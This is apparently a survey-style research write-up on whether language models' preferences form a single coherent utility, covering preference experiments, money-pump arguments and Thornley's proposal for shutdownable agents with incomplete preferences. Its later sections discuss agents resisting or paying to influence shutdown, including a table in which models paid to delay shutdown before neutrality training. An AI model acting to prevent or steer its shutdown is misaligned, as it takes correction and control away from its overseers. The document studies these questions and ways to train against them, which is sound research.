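| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 / 80.1 | 63.5 / 58.0 | 98.8 / 98.2 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 / 70.7 | 79.1 / 75.8 | 98.6 / 97.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 / 74.0 | 89.6 / 74.3 | 97.7 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 / 74.3 | 82.3 / 70.0 | 98.4 / 99.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 77.2 / 66.3 | 99.0 / 99.4 |
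| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 / 58.2 | 86.1 / 76.8 | 95.8 / 98.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 / – | 81.5 / – | 95.9 / – |
| Mistral Small | – / 59.8 | – / 84.0 | – / 98.9 |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 / – | 83.6 / – | 90.8 / – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 / – | 87.4 / – | not reported |

GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no training as an assistant, may have received its very low score partly because the researchers used its probabilities instead of its written answers. Probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so even when they are roughly flat, they would usually fall slightly somewhere.

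Ajayi and colleagues emphasise that reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more coherent. Among the six models tested with and without reasoning, the share of curves that never fall increased with reasoning in all but GLM-4.5 Hybrid. But the share of curves that rise decreased in all six, so some of the gain in coherence may come from curves that became flatter. When reasoning, the OpenAI models had a limit of 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for most of the others. The analysis leaves out replies without a readable answer, so it may exclude some of the harder comparisons.

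The 20 answers per question also contain less information than 20 independent answers would. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model will usually repeat the same answer ten times in each order. A win rate of 50% therefore often means that the model picked the same letter every time. The repetition also makes the trend test too likely to show a significant rise. If the test still shows none, the curve is probably close to flat.

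### Flat stretches and reversals

Suppose a model's preferences don't rank one of the fixed statements against the middle versions of a ladder. The worst versions should lose to the statement and the best should beat it. Improvements among the middle versions should make no systematic difference, so the curve should have a flat stretch there. The strict test allows this because it counts only falls in the curve as failures.

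A fall, or reversal, would instead violate transitivity. If a model prefers version 4 to the fixed statement, and version 5 to version 4, transitivity requires it to prefer version 5 to the statement, whether or not its preferences are complete. If it really preferred the statement to version 5, its preferences would be cyclic. The failures in the table are therefore not direct evidence of preferential gaps.

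They could still be an indirect result of gaps, because when a model has no ranking between two options but must pick one, small differences in wording may determine its choice. Suppose it has no ranking between the fixed statement and three neighbouring versions, and that each version and each order of the options gives it an independent, even chance of picking either side. At temperature 0 it repeats each pick, so each version wins 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. The chance that the win rate never falls across the three versions is then only 41%. If the model had no ranking for any of the seven versions, that chance would be only 3%. But if it always answered "A" when it had no ranking, the curve would stay flat at 50% across the gap and pass. Two models with the same gaps can therefore get very different scores.

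Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%. This suggests that the models seldom answered "A" in both orders, so they didn't usually deal with any gaps in their preferences that way. They may still have made arbitrary picks that depended on the wording. Noise around a single ranking could also cause reversals, especially because the strict test counts a drop from 20 wins to 19 the same as a drop from 20 to none. Many of the reversals seem to be small, since the closest curve that never changes direction accounts for 93% of the variation in the seven win rates on average.

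A version's position on the ladder also helps to predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting. For each ladder, they fitted a formula that gives every fixed statement its own strength and adds the same amount to the log-odds for each step up. For 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model, the formula predicted those choices significantly better than it did after they shuffled the versions. A single utility with noise would explain this, but so would a set of utilities that all rank the better versions higher.

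Reversals were most common on subjects where people disagree. Among models that answered without reasoning, 38% of curves about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion never fell, compared with 68% of those about life and species. With reasoning, the figures were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce conflicts in their training data, which would fit a mixture of orderings. However, a few unusual ladders could account for the difference, because personal freedom has only three ladders, religion one, and life and species four.

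### Seeing an improvement without changing the choice

The within-ladder comparisons test whether a model can tell better versions of an outcome from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the better version about 98% or 99% of the time. Yet its average curves are notably flat, and it has the smallest share of rising curves. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fall but only 58.0% rise, so at least 22.1% pass the strict test without a detectable rise. Improvements that it picked out in direct comparisons therefore often had no effect on whether it chose the outcome over something else.

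A flat curve suggests a preferential gap only where neither side clearly wins. A curve that is flat at 0% or 100% has a simpler explanation. It will be flat at 0% if the fixed statement describes something far better than even the best version, because the statement will then win all seven comparisons, and flat at 100% if the statement describes something far worse than even the worst version.

The prediction test supports the simpler explanation. When the researchers shuffled the versions, their formula could use little except the identity of the fixed statement. Its accuracy at separating wins from losses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was then about 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest of any model, and 0.53 for Nemotron without reasoning. Opus's choices therefore depended heavily on which fixed statement the ladder was compared with. The high share of win rates near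 0% and 100% also suggests this.

GPT-5.4 shows the opposite pattern. Without reasoning, it chose the better version within a ladder 99.0% of the time, and 77.2% of its curves rise, but only 41.3% never fall. At least 35.9% of its curves must therefore rise overall but fall at some point, as must at least 60.8% for GPT-5.4 nano. Both models distinguish the improved versions and usually respond to the improvements, but not steadily. They depart from a single ranking mainly through these reversals, and explaining them requires noise, several orderings or arbitrary picks.

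Researchers could run a sharper test on the same data by finding versions that won about half their comparisons with a fixed statement and checking how often the next version up beat the same statement. GPT-5.4's 1% error rate within ladders is an average over all pairs of versions, including easy ones such as the best against the worst. But even if every error came from neighbouring versions, the model would have chosen the better neighbour about 96.5% of the time. If the next version up also won only about half its comparisons with the fixed statement, a single utility with equal noise could not explain both results. Comparing versions from different ladders would let researchers improve either side, and so test for unequal noise too.

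## Whether fitted rankings predict prices, gambles and actions

If one utility function governs an agent's choices, it should predict the agent's behavior across different tasks. If Ana would choose the walking week over the city week, she should also be willing to pay more for it, and she should compete at least as hard to win it as she would to win the city week. Most experiments so far asked models to compare outcomes, and a ranking that predicts those answers may predict little else. If the ranking fails to predict behavior in other tasks, the model may have several utilities, or gaps in its preferences that it fills differently in different tasks. Asking the question may also create the preference, or the model may have no stable preference.

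### Two ways to ask for a price

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers about money fit one utility function. In each prompt, they described what a person wants from a flight, apartment or hotel room, then asked one of two questions. They asked either for the most this person would pay for an item or, given two items with prices, how much one price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If an offer's utility is the value of the item minus its price, the answers must agree. Suppose Ana would pay at most $900 for the walking week and $1,000 for the city week, and both cost $700. The price of the city week would then have to rise by $100 to make her indifferent.

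The researchers asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 questions each and averaged 15 answers per question. Although they let each item take any value, five models failed the test for all nine descriptions of a person, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four. The best-fitting values were typically off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

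Subtracting one maximum price from the other gave a significantly different result from the direct answer in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. But the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of the 48 comparisons, so the models' rankings were more stable than their dollar amounts.

A mixture of utilities can't easily explain these failures. Suppose a third of the answers to every question come from one dollar utility and the rest from another. The average answers then combine the two utilities in fixed proportions. Such a combination is itself a dollar utility, so the averages would pass the test. They could fail only if the proportions changed from question to question.

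Gaps in preferences could explain the failures, but only with a rule for naming prices. Suppose the walking week is worth $1,400 on one of Ana's utilities and $800 on the other, and the city week is worth $800 and $1,400. If she will pay no more for a week than the lower of its two values, she will pay at most $800 for either, so they look equally valuable. But if both cost the same, she will need a $600 discount on the city week to be sure it is at least as good as the walking week, and the same discount on the walking week to be sure of the reverse. If she averaged her utilities instead, each week would be worth $1,100 and all her answers would agree.

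Ford and colleagues also split a change in a single feature into small steps and added up the answers. For every model, the total was further from the direct answer, on average, with eight or 16 steps than with two. Small errors in each answer, such as rounding to a convenient sum, could add up over more steps. Ana's caution would not usually widen the gap, because the same utility would give the lowest value at every step. The result suggests that the models construct at least part of each answer when asked, though the test covered only four such changes.

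The evidence about the models' own preferences is indirect, because the models were estimating what someone else would pay. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same however much the person has already spent, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget.

### Choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher

An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used such pairs in the 1970s to demonstrate the preference reversals mentioned earlier, in which people choose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price for the riskier one. A single utility can't produce both answers, because the gamble a person prefers must also be worth a larger sure sum to them.

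A 2026 experiment found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight in which one gamble was plainly better. In separate sessions, each model chose between the gambles and set a selling price for each. The experiment made 25,920 calls in total, across three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions.

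Disagreement is the probability that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices favour different gambles. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, this probability is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The table gives the average results for the main prompt format.

| Disagreement | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
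|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total | 48.4% | 30.7% |

Disagreement was rare when one gamble was plainly better. It fell with more reasoning in all four models, but remained common.

The difference between the first two rows looks systematic, but noise could cause some of it if prices are noisier than choices. If a model always chose the safer gamble but its two prices came out in random order, its prices would contradict its choices half the time, always by putting the riskier gamble higher. Counting the pairs in which the model's usual choice conflicts with its usual price order would give better evidence of a reversal.

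A mixture of utilities could produce a real preference reversal, in which the model usually chooses the safer of two gambles but usually puts a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose the safer and riskier gambles are worth $7 and $6 under one utility, $9 and $8 under a second, and $5 and $10 under a third, and the model draws one of these utilities at random for each question. It will choose the safer gamble two times in three. But it prices each gamble in a separate question, so there are nine equally likely pairs of prices, and the riskier gamble has the higher price in six of them.

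Incompleteness alone doesn't predict a reversal, because a gap in Ana's preferences doesn't determine which gamble she chooses or what price she names. Suppose the safer gamble is worth $7 on one of her utilities and $8 on the other, and the riskier one is worth $5 and $9. If she chooses by the lower of each gamble's two values, she takes the safer one. If she sells only at a price that both utilities accept, she asks $8 for the safer gamble and $9 for the riskier one, so her prices reverse her choice. If she averaged her utilities in both tasks, there would be no reversal. Experimenters could test whether she follows the cautious rule by asking for buying prices instead. Under that rule she would pay at most $7 for the safer gamble and $5 for the riskier one, so the reversal should disappear.

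A simpler explanation is that being asked to choose may draw attention to the chance of winning, while being asked for a price may draw attention to the size of the prize. This predicts the direction of the reversals without special assumptions about the model's utilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) fits a utility function for money to models' decisions about contracts and finds every model risk-averse. Risk aversion alone can't explain the reversals, because it favours the safer gamble when the average payoffs are equal but also lowers the price of the riskier one. However, a model that chose cautiously but priced each gamble at its average payoff would reverse whenever the riskier gamble had a slightly higher average.

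### Preferred outcomes as rewards for better work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. The seven models first chose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. As mentioned earlier, a single utility predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. That figure is an average over 28 combinations of model and domain, which ranged from 88.9% to 100%. Accuracy was highest for religions and lowest for policies.

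Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese for a competition. The researchers told the model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a specified outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

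| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of entries, is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference.

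Comparing how well a model writes for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes is a weak test of whether it maximises utility. Writing better has no obvious downside for a model, so an agent that valued both outcomes should do its best for either. But it should write better when lives depend on winning than when nothing does. The models wrote no better, even when the promised outcome was saving 1,000 people. They could have done so, since a plea for effort improved their work.

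Gaps in the models' preferences and conflicting utilities are unlikely explanations, because they matter most for pairs that are hard to rank, and these outcomes came from opposite ends of rankings that predicted choices well. The rankings may describe only how the models answer comparison questions, or training may stop the models' preferences from affecting how well they write.

Promises of harmful outcomes, worded in the same way, led the models to write worse entries, so the models didn't ignore the stated consequences. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the researchers chose, so the worse entries may reflect that training rather than a general tendency to work for preferred outcomes.

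### Advice, refusals and effort

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that models' preferences predict their advice much better than their performance. Five unnamed frontier models compared 72 possible recipients of donations. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly for half of the recipients. They also correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice about which of two recipients a user should support, and at 0.80 to 0.91 with how the models would divide $100,000. However, asking a model which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one it prefers.

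The models also refused to advise more often when the recipients ranked low, especially when both did. This complicates experiments that let a model decline, because refusals caused by gaps in the model's preferences should be most common for pairs that are hard to compare, wherever those pairs stand in the ranking.

Slama and colleagues tested whether models perform better for recipients they prefer. They asked yes/no questions about short passages and told the models that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity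 challenges, but they compared only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training to be helpful may stop preferences from affecting performance, or that the preferences are learned associations too weak to affect it much.

Other tests show preferences influencing behaviour even when the user asks for a random choice. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pick randomly between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could use to randomise. A forced choice that looks arbitrary may therefore still reflect a preference.

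In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with the result of the writing competition. The results may differ because the transfer itself helps the recipient, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of a promised reward.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

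A decision under uncertainty depends on both beliefs and preferences, so researchers need to know one to infer the other. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate session, the models had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers then estimated the relative penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the models' choices, allowing for noise in those choices.

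For example, suppose a false positive carries a penalty of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing illness and 4p for ruling it out. The best decision is to rule it out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Deferral therefore needn't indicate incomplete preferences, because an agent with complete preferences will defer whenever the alternatives have higher expected penalties.

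The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and either the costs it reported or the costs the researchers fitted. For the last column, the prompt included the probability the model had stated earlier, and the researchers refitted the costs.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
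| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The costs have an advantage because they were fitted to the same decisions they are meant to explain. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to explain with a very low cost of deferral.

The fitted costs changed when the prompt supplied a probability. The models deferred less, as if deferral had become more costly, even when the probability was one they had reported themselves. An agent with stable costs that was already using this probability would have had no reason to change its decisions. Either the new prompt changed the costs, or the models had not based their original decisions on the probabilities they reported. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in those probabilities made little difference to the fitted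 costs, but the models could still have ignored the probabilities altogether.

They also predicted how much supplying the true probabilities would improve the model's decisions if the costs stayed fixed. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation was 0.75 when they instead used costs fitted after the probabilities were supplied. One set of costs can therefore describe a model's decisions well under one prompt but not under another.

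Agreement between beliefs and actions doesn't show that an agent has a single utility either. The tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also allow for agents that consider a set of utilities and maximise the lowest expected value among them. This is one way to choose between options that the utilities rank differently.

### Preferences and mistakes in three games

When a model contributes little to a shared fund, it may care little about its partner, or it may have failed to think ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together. Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In one, contributions cost the player money but raised the pair's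 total earnings. In another, the players risked a loss if they contributed too little between them, and in the third they could deplete a shared resource. The researchers describe the model's preferences by

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X and Y are the model's and its partner's earnings, and E is an environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e apply to money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. Other parameters allow for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and random lapses.

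The researchers fitted the same utility to 15 tests that didn't involve a game, such as dividing money between two people. The models gave their own and their partner's earnings about equal weight in these tests, but gave their partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. The difference remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so a failure to think ahead can't fully explain it.

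The researchers also gave the models 23 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. A behavioural model fitted to a language model's choices in one game usually predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as a benchmark based on the persona's intended priorities and perfect play. This is evidence that language models have some stable preferences. But the transfer had limits. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the game with a risk of loss but 0.423 in the game with a shared resource.

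An agent with a selfish utility and an impartial one could follow the impartial utility in tests and the selfish one in games. But the gap between the utilities wouldn't explain the difference in behaviour without a further assumption about why the setting determines which one the agent follows. Abels and colleagues also caution that their method may not uniquely separate preferences from mistakes, and that they used only one wording for each game and persona. Presenting the payoffs from a final round as a simple division of money would help show whether the models were responding to the payoffs or to their description in the game.

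## What each model implies for arguments that advanced agents must maximise utility

No experiment yet shows that a language model maximises a single utility in everything it does. The claim that future agents will do so depends on the argument mentioned at the start, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility will sometimes end up with a dominated outcome, such as finishing a series of trades with less than it could have kept.
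2. Sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated outcomes.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument that advanced agents must maximise utility to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He notes that its conclusion concerns only behaviour, so an agent could satisfy it without calculating any utilities. He also requires the conclusion to help us predict what such agents will do. This is harder to meet than it looks, because a utility function can value anything. For example, an agent that just twitches on the ground maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

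Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish the first premise, because it concerns only which preferences a utility function can represent. Thornley makes this point about a list of theorems that writers on AI safety have cited. One of them, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Support for the premise has to come from money pumps, which are series of trades that exploit a violation of a particular axiom.

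Bales finds no money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay the penny to avoid any risk of C, whether 10%, 0.1% or smaller. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though the payment may seem excessive. Bales doubts that advanced agents would necessarily avoid such behaviour. Money pumps therefore support at most three of the four axioms.

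### A pump for cycles

Suppose Ana prefers the mountains to the city, the city to the beach, and the beach to the mountains, each by more than a dollar. She has booked the beach. A travel agent offers to switch her to the city for $1, then to the mountains for $1, then back to the beach for $1. She accepts each offer and ends up with her original booking, $3 poorer.

If she knows about the offers in advance, she can do better. She foresees that she would exchange the mountains for the beach, so moving from the city to the mountains would end with her at the beach. She prefers the city to the beach, so she stays in the city.

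But foresight doesn't help if the travel agent asks different questions. Suppose the agent first asks whether she will pay $1 to settle on the mountains now. If she declines, the agent asks whether she will settle on the city. If she declines again, she chooses between the beach and the mountains. She knows she would choose the beach at the last question, so she would settle on the city at the second. That makes the first question a choice between the mountains for $1 and the city, and she pays. She could have had the mountains for free by declining twice and then choosing them.

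Each of these steps follows from a strict preference. To avoid the loss, Ana would have to act against one of her preferences. For example, she could decide at the start to take the mountains at the last question, and then do so even though she prefers the beach.

### A pump for gaps, and Thornley's reply

Ana can't rank the city week (C) against the walking week, either with an extra $20 (W+) or without it (W). She may therefore trade W+ for C and then C for W, which leaves her $20 poorer. This couldn't happen if her preferences were complete and transitive. She would give up W+ only for something at least as good, so she would prefer that to W and refuse the second trade.

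Unlike the pump for cycles, this one doesn't force Ana to lose anything, because her preferences permit both trades but require neither. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson still thinks it shows that incomplete preferences are irrational. He assumes that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options still open to it. Someone who has only ever had a choice between C and W may take W, so Ana may take W too, even though she gave up W+ to get C. Rationality would then permit every step towards a dominated outcome, and Gustafsson blames her preferences for this.

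Thornley replies that an agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. Ana may exchange W+ for C, but she keeps C when the travel agent offers her W. She hasn't completed her preferences, because she would still have no ranking of C and W if she had never held W+.

The policy also never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her later choices. Suppose she turns down A in order to choose between B and C later. She would do this only if at least one of them, say C, is not worse than A. The policy could force her to take C when she prefers B only if it ruled out B for being worse than A. But if B is worse than A and C is worse than B, then C is worse than A by transitivity, which contradicts the assumption.

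The proof fails for cyclic preferences. If Ana has given up the beach for the city, the policy forbids her to take the mountains, because she prefers the beach to the mountains. But she also prefers the mountains to the city, so following the policy means acting against that preference. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore has a reason to change them to avoid losses, while an agent with incomplete preferences only needs to remember what it has turned down.

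The argument about AI is a prediction, so an agent that avoids losses by remembering past options would refute it, even if the policy is irrational, as Gustafsson could argue, because it lets past options affect present choices. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. Bales, who wants only to model how advanced agents behave, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose, though he doesn't defend this at length.

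### A general rule for choosing plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends Thornley's policy to choices involving chance. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Under his rule, the agent considers the plans its preferences now allow and follows any that was not strictly worse than another at an earlier point.

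The rule builds on one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete or transitive preferences. Under Bradley's rule, the agent eliminates every option that is worse than another, then every option exactly as good as an eliminated one, and so on. At least one option always survives if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means that no chain of "at least as good as" judgments that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point.

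This condition treats gaps and intransitive ties differently, even though both can produce the same strict preferences. If Ana has gaps between C and both walking weeks, the rule eliminates W and lets her take W+ or C. If she is indifferent between C and each walking week, eliminating W also eliminates C, which then eliminates W+ and leaves her with no options. Petersen's guarantees therefore cover an agent whose preferences are transitive but have gaps, but not an agent whose indifference is intransitive.

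Petersen proves that his rule protects an agent that knows the possible sequences of choices and reasons backwards from the end, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The rule also protects an agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at each point, as long as the probabilities don't depend on its later plans.

The rule does let past refusals determine later choices. Once Ana has given up W+ for C, she will always keep C when someone offers her W, as if she preferred C. Petersen calls this trammelling, and asks whether an agent that makes enough choices will end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. He and Eric Chen argue that it won't if it knows what choices lie ahead. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule may set off arbitrarily towards hay or water. We can then predict where it will end up, but this shows only which plan it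 chose, and the other plan was just as acceptable when it set off.

If new options appear unexpectedly, some trammelling can occur, but only within limits. Petersen divides the options into classes so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. He proves that the agent can always choose among the best options from the different classes.

This limit doesn't apply to ordinary gaps like Ana's, which a large enough improvement closes. She can rank the walking week with $120 against both the plain walking week and the city week, but can't rank the last two against each other, so her options don't divide into such classes. The result applies to an agent with gaps that no improvement can close.

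### Contracts between utilities

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences will still move towards a single utility. They model the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility and a veto over any change, and point out that the subagents can often gain by making a contract.

Ana's holidays show how this could work. Suppose she has the beach week, worth 4 on both of her utilities, u and v, and gives it up only for something she prefers. A coin toss will decide whether she is offered the walking week (8 on u and 2 on v) or the city week (2 on u and 8 on v). Without a prior commitment, she would refuse either offer because it would lower one of her utilities. But before the toss, accepting whichever offer she gets has an expected value of 5 on both utilities, so she prefers committing to accept over keeping the beach week. Once she has committed,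 she behaves as if she were maximising u + v, which is 10 for either offer and 8 for the beach week.

If an agent with several utility functions can randomise between plans, the combinations of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. An undominated plan lies on the outer edge of this set. A line that touches the set at that point gives a weight to each utility, and the plan maximises the weighted sum. So any such agent that picks an undominated plan and sticks to it will act, within that plan, like an agent with one utility function.

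But Ana's preferences don't determine the weights. She could also plan to accept the walking week and refuse the city week, which has expected utilities of 6 and 3, or do the opposite, for 3 and 6. No other plan dominates either of these. If $20 is added to the walking week, accepting both offers is worth 5.5 on each utility, but accepting only the city week is still undominated, with 6 on v. By the small-improvement test, there is therefore a gap between whole plans, even though each plan is consistent with maximising a single utility. Another day, facing the same choices, she may follow a plan with different weights.

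Wentworth objected, in the discussion of Petersen's article, that this merely moves the completion of preferences to the first moment, and that safety depends on how the agent behaves once it has chosen a plan, which might include preventing its own shutdown. Petersen answered that the range of acceptable plans has not shrunk, and that Thornley's shutdown proposal adds further conditions on how the agent chooses among them. Both points seem right. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is a good reason to expect a capable planner to look coherent in any one series of choices it foresees, but a much weaker reason to expect the same utility function to fit the next series. Gaps in preferences don't by themselves ensure that a plan is safe.

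### Pressure towards coherence

Even if no theorem shows that agents must be coherent, the consequences of incoherence may push them to become more coherent over time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three sources of this pressure: the agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, and more coherent competitors may outperform it.

She gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. One could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant's actual goal is for its user to have money and gym access, it has a reason to change how it compares offers.

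Grace expects the pressure to affect ranges of indecision too. If an agent has no preference between a red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15, she thinks it is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly 12 blue ones than to acquire an entirely new goal. But if the agent remembers what it has turned down, as Thornley suggests, it can keep the range without ending up worse off, so the pressure to settle on 12 is weaker. The remaining pressure comes from the effort of keeping track of past options, and perhaps from the convenience of a single number. Grace admits that we don't know how strong these forces are, and they haven't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

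### Gaps as a safety feature

If completeness helps to make agents resist shutdown, developers might deliberately train agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers a good two-hour job to a bad two-hour job, but has no preference between any two-hour job and any three-hour job.

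The design needs gaps in the agent's preferences that remain however much either option is improved. Petersen's limit on trammelling covers gaps of this kind. Indifference wouldn't work, because an agent that was indifferent between a two-hour job and each of two three-hour jobs would also have to be indifferent between the three-hour jobs, and would have no reason to do the better one.

Thornley shows that, with some further conditions, these preferences lead to neutrality: the agent never gives up anything of value to make one trajectory length more likely than another. In one test of the idea, a model must write a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of early shutdown, which would yield a speech scoring 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, which would yield a 9. The model can spend time cutting the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Interfering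 in this way raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises the expected score will do it. A neutral agent won't, because interfering lowers its score whether shutdown comes early or late.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first trained simple agents to behave this way in gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent collects coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used the same method on neural networks. Each maze has a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same maze 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier attempts, and its reward for a coin of value c is

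r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen the same trajectory length, k is how many lengths are available, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one in its first two attempts. On the third attempt, the longer one multiplies its reward by 0.9 and the shorter one by about 1.11. Varying the length pays, but an agent with no memory can't take turns, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

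An even split between two lengths gives a neutrality score of 1. In 200 unfamiliar mazes, agents trained with this reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm, while agents trained to collect coins in the usual way scored 0. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had chosen, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better in the training mazes, so the neutral agents' randomness may have reduced overfitting.

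A June 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two language models with 8 billion parameters. The training questions had fixed outcomes, such as a policy memo scoring 7 in the default time or 10 with extra time. The researchers then tested the models on 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech.

| Model | Chose the longer trajectory | Paid to influence shutdown | Paying was the likeliest answer |
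|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before training | 99.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3, after training | 48.7% | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1, before training | 78.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1, after training | 50.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% |

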